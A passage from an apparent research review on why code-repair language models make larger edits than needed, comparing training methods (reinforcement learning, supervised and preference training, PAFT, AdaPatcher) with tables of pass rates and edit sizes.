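Only the version with one bug per program includes the untrained model's repair scores. In that version, reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate barely changed, from 74.5% to 75.3%. Training on the model's own smallest repairs cut the excess only to 0.061, with a pass rate of 75.8%. With supervised training on minimal fixes, the pass rate again fell sharply, to 39.0%.

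Preference optimisation behaved differently in the two versions. With one bug per program, its excess was only 0.013, but its pass rate fell to 64.0%. The researchers did not search widely for the best training settings, so the ranking of the methods may partly reflect how well the chosen settings suited each one. When they cut reinforcement learning's attempts from 16 to 8 per program, to match the other methods, it still passed 76.3% of the unseen bugs with an excess of 0.030, so its advantage did not come simply from generating more attempts.

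### A preference or a missing skill?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is "largely a learnable preference rather than a new coding skill". They use "preference" to mean a default way of answering, which need not involve human raters. If they are right, small working repairs should already appear among the model's attempts before training, whereas a model that lacked the skill would rarely write one.

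The results of training the model on its own smallest repairs fit the second possibility. The untrained model produced every example, yet training on them reduced its excess by about a third in the one-bug version. Ke and colleagues' larger model could also produce minimal repairs for most of their Python bugs before training. Both results concern short programs with planted bugs, but on those programs the models clearly could make small repairs before they were trained to.

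Zhu and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on their LoRA runs, in which training changes only a small add-on, or adapter. For each matrix of weights W that the adapter modifies, the model uses

new weights = W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scale. A and B are narrow matrices, and their shared width is the adapter's rank. If W has 2,560 rows and columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter for it has 5,120 trainable numbers, and a rank-64 adapter has 327,680, about 5% as many as W. If an adapter this small can reproduce the effect of training every weight, the change was probably modest.

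| Adapter rank | Pass rate, unseen bugs | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 | −2.2 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 | −2.2 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 | −0.5 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 | −1.1 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 | +0.1 |
| Full training | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The rank-64 adapter nearly matches full training, but that doesn't show whether training changed a preference or taught a skill, because small adapters can teach skills too. In *Less is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter open model, with a LoRA adapter, and the share of programs it repaired rose from 10.7% to 28.1%.

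The pass rate stopped improving at adapter rank 16, while excess editing kept falling up to rank 64, which fits the preference explanation less well. If restraint were a simple preference, I would expect the smallest adapters to learn it first. But larger adapters may just learn more in the same number of steps, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test.

The tests on real bugs are better evidence that training changed a general habit, because the training had used only planted Python bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, using only bugs whose fix lies within one method.

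| Model | Pass rate | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14 billion, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion, reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The smaller model's excess editing fell by almost half, and its pass rate barely changed. If the model had only learned to undo planted Python bugs, this reduction probably would not have carried over to another language. However, the pass rates are very low, so the edit sizes come from a small share of the bugs, and the trained and untrained models may have solved different ones.

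The preference explanation is well supported for bugs that a model can already fix. It doesn't extend to bugs the model can't fix, because edit size is measured only on working repairs. The largest model in these training runs has 14 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model. However, instructing frontier models to preserve the original code made their repairs smaller without any training, which suggests that they can already make smaller edits too.

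### Do ordinary training examples lack a reason to preserve code?

*PAFT* proposes a more specific cause. Standard supervised training weights every token of the correct program equally, so it gives the model no explicit signal about which tokens to keep and which to change. PAFT matches the buggy program against the fixed one and gives double weight to the tokens that appear in both. It also trains the model to predict both the prompt and the answer, and orders the training examples from small changes to large ones.

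When most of a program is copied, doubling the weight on copied tokens barely changes their share of the total weight. Suppose the fixed program has 100 tokens and 98 of them also appear in the buggy one. Standard training already gives the copied tokens 98% of the weight, and doubling their weight raises that to 196/198, or about 99%. Ordinary training on bug fixes therefore rewards copying heavily, even though it never labels a token as worth preserving. Copied tokens are also easy to predict, so each contributes little error for the model to learn from.

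To test whether the extra weight matters, the researchers trained three open models on 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs from programming exercises and contest problems. They tested the models on Defects4J and on HumanEval-Java, a set of short Java functions with bugs. Each cell below gives the pass rate, then the average number of characters changed in working repairs.

| Model and test | Untrained | Standard supervised training | Full PAFT method |
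|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Defects4J | 9.7%, 190.7 | 10.2%, 101.8 | 13.0%, 68.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Defects4J | 7.9%, 137.9 | 6.8%, 110.2 | 10.1%, 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Defects4J | 5.8%, 142.9 | 6.1%, 93.5 | 10.1%, 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval-Java | 44.8%, 257.7 | 51.3%, 76.0 | 57.3%, 69.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B, HumanEval-Java | 30.9%, 233.3 | 33.0%, 100.4 | 50.4%, 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval-Java | 11.0%, 285.2 | 19.1%, 112.8 | 21.7%, 103.3 |

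Standard supervised training on bug fixes reduced the size of edits in all six comparisons, and the pass rate fell in only one. In five of the six, it achieved more than 70% of the full method's reduction. The lack of a training signal to preserve existing code may explain some of the excess editing, but training on bug fixes alone produced most of the reduction.

*PAFT* also limits what we can conclude about examples from Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Their supervised training failed on unseen bugs, while the same kind of training in *PAFT* carried over to real Java bugs. The *PAFT* examples contain a wide variety of human mistakes, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 14 mechanical types. The *PAFT* researchers also trained only a rank-32 adapter, which may have protected the models' existing abilities. Neither study varied these factors separately, and the *PAFT* researchers didn't check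 whether their models got worse at writing new code.

The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time, using DeepSeek-Coder on Defects4J. With every part except the extra weight on copied tokens, edits averaged 111.2 characters. Doubling the weight reduced the average to 80.7, but quadrupling it gave 106.9. The researchers suggest that too much weight makes the model favour copying at the expense of learning the edit. That might explain fewer successful repairs, but it doesn't clearly explain larger edits. Some of this variation may be chance, because there were so few working patches and each version solved a different set of bugs.

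In one of their examples, DeepSeek-Coder had to fix the bug described at the start of this report, which needs only `break` changed to `continue`. After standard supervised training on bug fixes, the model no longer rewrote the code and its repair worked, but it added a defensive check for null or empty strings. After the full method, it changed only the one token. A single example can't establish whether rewriting or defensive checks are harder to remove.

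### Does finding the bug first make edits smaller?

Dai and colleagues give the plainest version of the whole-code explanation. They say developers train models on general material, such as comments paired with code and questions paired with solutions, so the models repair programs by rewriting them. They didn't test this by changing the training material, so the explanation remains grade (d). Their experiments bear more directly on another possible cause, that models rewrite code because they haven't located the bug.

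Their system, AdaPatcher, divides a repair between two models. A locating model takes the buggy program, a failed test and the values of the variables as the program ran, and copies out the program with a minus sign in front of each line that needs changing. A repairing model takes the marked program and writes the corrected version. Dai and colleagues trained CodeLlama for both roles on about 50,000 examples, each pairing someone's failed answer to a programming problem with the same person's later correct one.

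GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also served as repairing models. Because they were not retrained, their results isolate the effect of giving a model a program with the suspect lines already marked. The last column shows the share of the repaired program's lines that came from the original.

| Repairing model | Model that marked the lines | Programs repaired | Lines kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 62.8% | 27.4% |
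| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 63.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | Trained CodeLlama | 67.6% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained CodeLlama | 53.2% | 61.2% |

Marking the lines first nearly doubled the share of code that each model kept, but more accurate marks didn't increase it further. When two people checked the marked lines in 900 programs, the trained CodeLlama matched their judgment far more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o repaired more programs when it followed CodeLlama's marks, but it kept slightly more of the original code when it followed its own.

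The effect seems to come more from committing to a location before writing than from finding the right one. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that an instruction to locate the bug first cut one model's excess rewriting by more than half. Marked lines may also act as an instruction to leave everything else alone, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, two models rewrote much less when the task was structured differently, with no change to their training, which is hard to explain if they lacked the ability to preserve code.

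AdaPatcher's training also included a preference stage that favoured smaller repairs, but it had almost no effect on how much code the model kept. The CodeLlama version kept 57.2% of the lines with this stage and 56.8% without it, and repaired slightly more programs without it. Each training pair contrasted a correct repair that changed little with an incorrect one that changed more, so the model could learn to tell them apart by correctness alone. When Zhu and colleagues used the same training objective on their own pairs, the model's repairs had an excess of 0.064 on unseen bugs, but only 71.8% of them passed. Preference training can apparently affect edit size, but how much depends on the pairs and the settings.

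### From a remedy to a cause

Reinforcement learning with a size penalty would probably shrink a model's edits whichever stage of training had enlarged them, so a reduction doesn't show which stage was the cause. The preservation instruction has the same limitation.

In terms of probability, a result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The comparison is the ratio

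P(the remedy works | the habit came from pretraining) / P(the remedy works | the habit came from later rewards)

If a remedy has about a 0.9 probability of working under either explanation, its success doesn't change their relative odds. But if none of the methods had reduced edit size without losing correct repairs, that would have suggested that the model lacked the skill. Since some methods did work, the training experiments count against inability as the main cause, at least in small models and on bugs they can fix.

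Training experiments also show that changing a model's default editing behavior takes little compute. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 100 steps of reinforcement learning take about three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, according to Zhu and colleagues. Differences in late training could therefore explain some of the gaps between companies' models. The experiments don't show that they do, since a company might just as well get a model that edits sparingly through its choice of examples or pretraining data.

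The success of a size penalty also doesn't show that its absence caused the problem. Zhong and colleagues' remedy for models that rewrite other models' code likewise doesn't show what causes the rewriting. The experiments on correctness-only rewards described earlier test more directly whether the lack of a size penalty is the cause.

Reinforcement learning reduces over-editing better than supervised training does, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. It may work better simply because the model practises on its own attempts and gets feedback on each one. One training method can easily remove a habit that a model learned through another.

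### Would cleaner training sessions produce leaner patches?

Developers can fine-tune an agent on records of earlier sessions that ended in a working patch. If those patches contain unneeded blocks of code, the agent also learns to write them. Goel and colleagues propose removing the blocks that the tests don't need before using the sessions for supervised training, but they haven't tried it.

Researchers could use the proposal to test the data explanation by training one copy of an open model on the original sessions and another on the stripped versions, and keeping an untrained copy for comparison. If the explanation is right, the copy trained on the original sessions should write more unneeded code than the one trained on the stripped versions. That difference alone wouldn't show that ordinary sessions cause the habit. If the copy trained on the original sessions wrote no more unneeded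 code than the untrained copy, the stripped sessions would only be another remedy. If it wrote more, that would be grade (a) evidence that surplus code in training sessions can increase over-editing.

Stripping the sessions well would be difficult. In the stricter check described earlier, about a third of the agents' blocks that the task tests didn't require matched the developer's behaviour. Removing those could teach a model to leave out behaviour that the project wanted. Goel and colleagues also undid blocks one at a time, so two blocks that each look unnecessary might not both be removable. Researchers would have to rerun the tests after every removal and correct any later steps in which the agent reads or tests code that no longer exists.

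The effect might also be small, since agents already left little unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified. Because supervised training on minimal fixes did so badly on unfamiliar bugs, a fair test would have to use projects and kinds of task that the training sessions didn't include.
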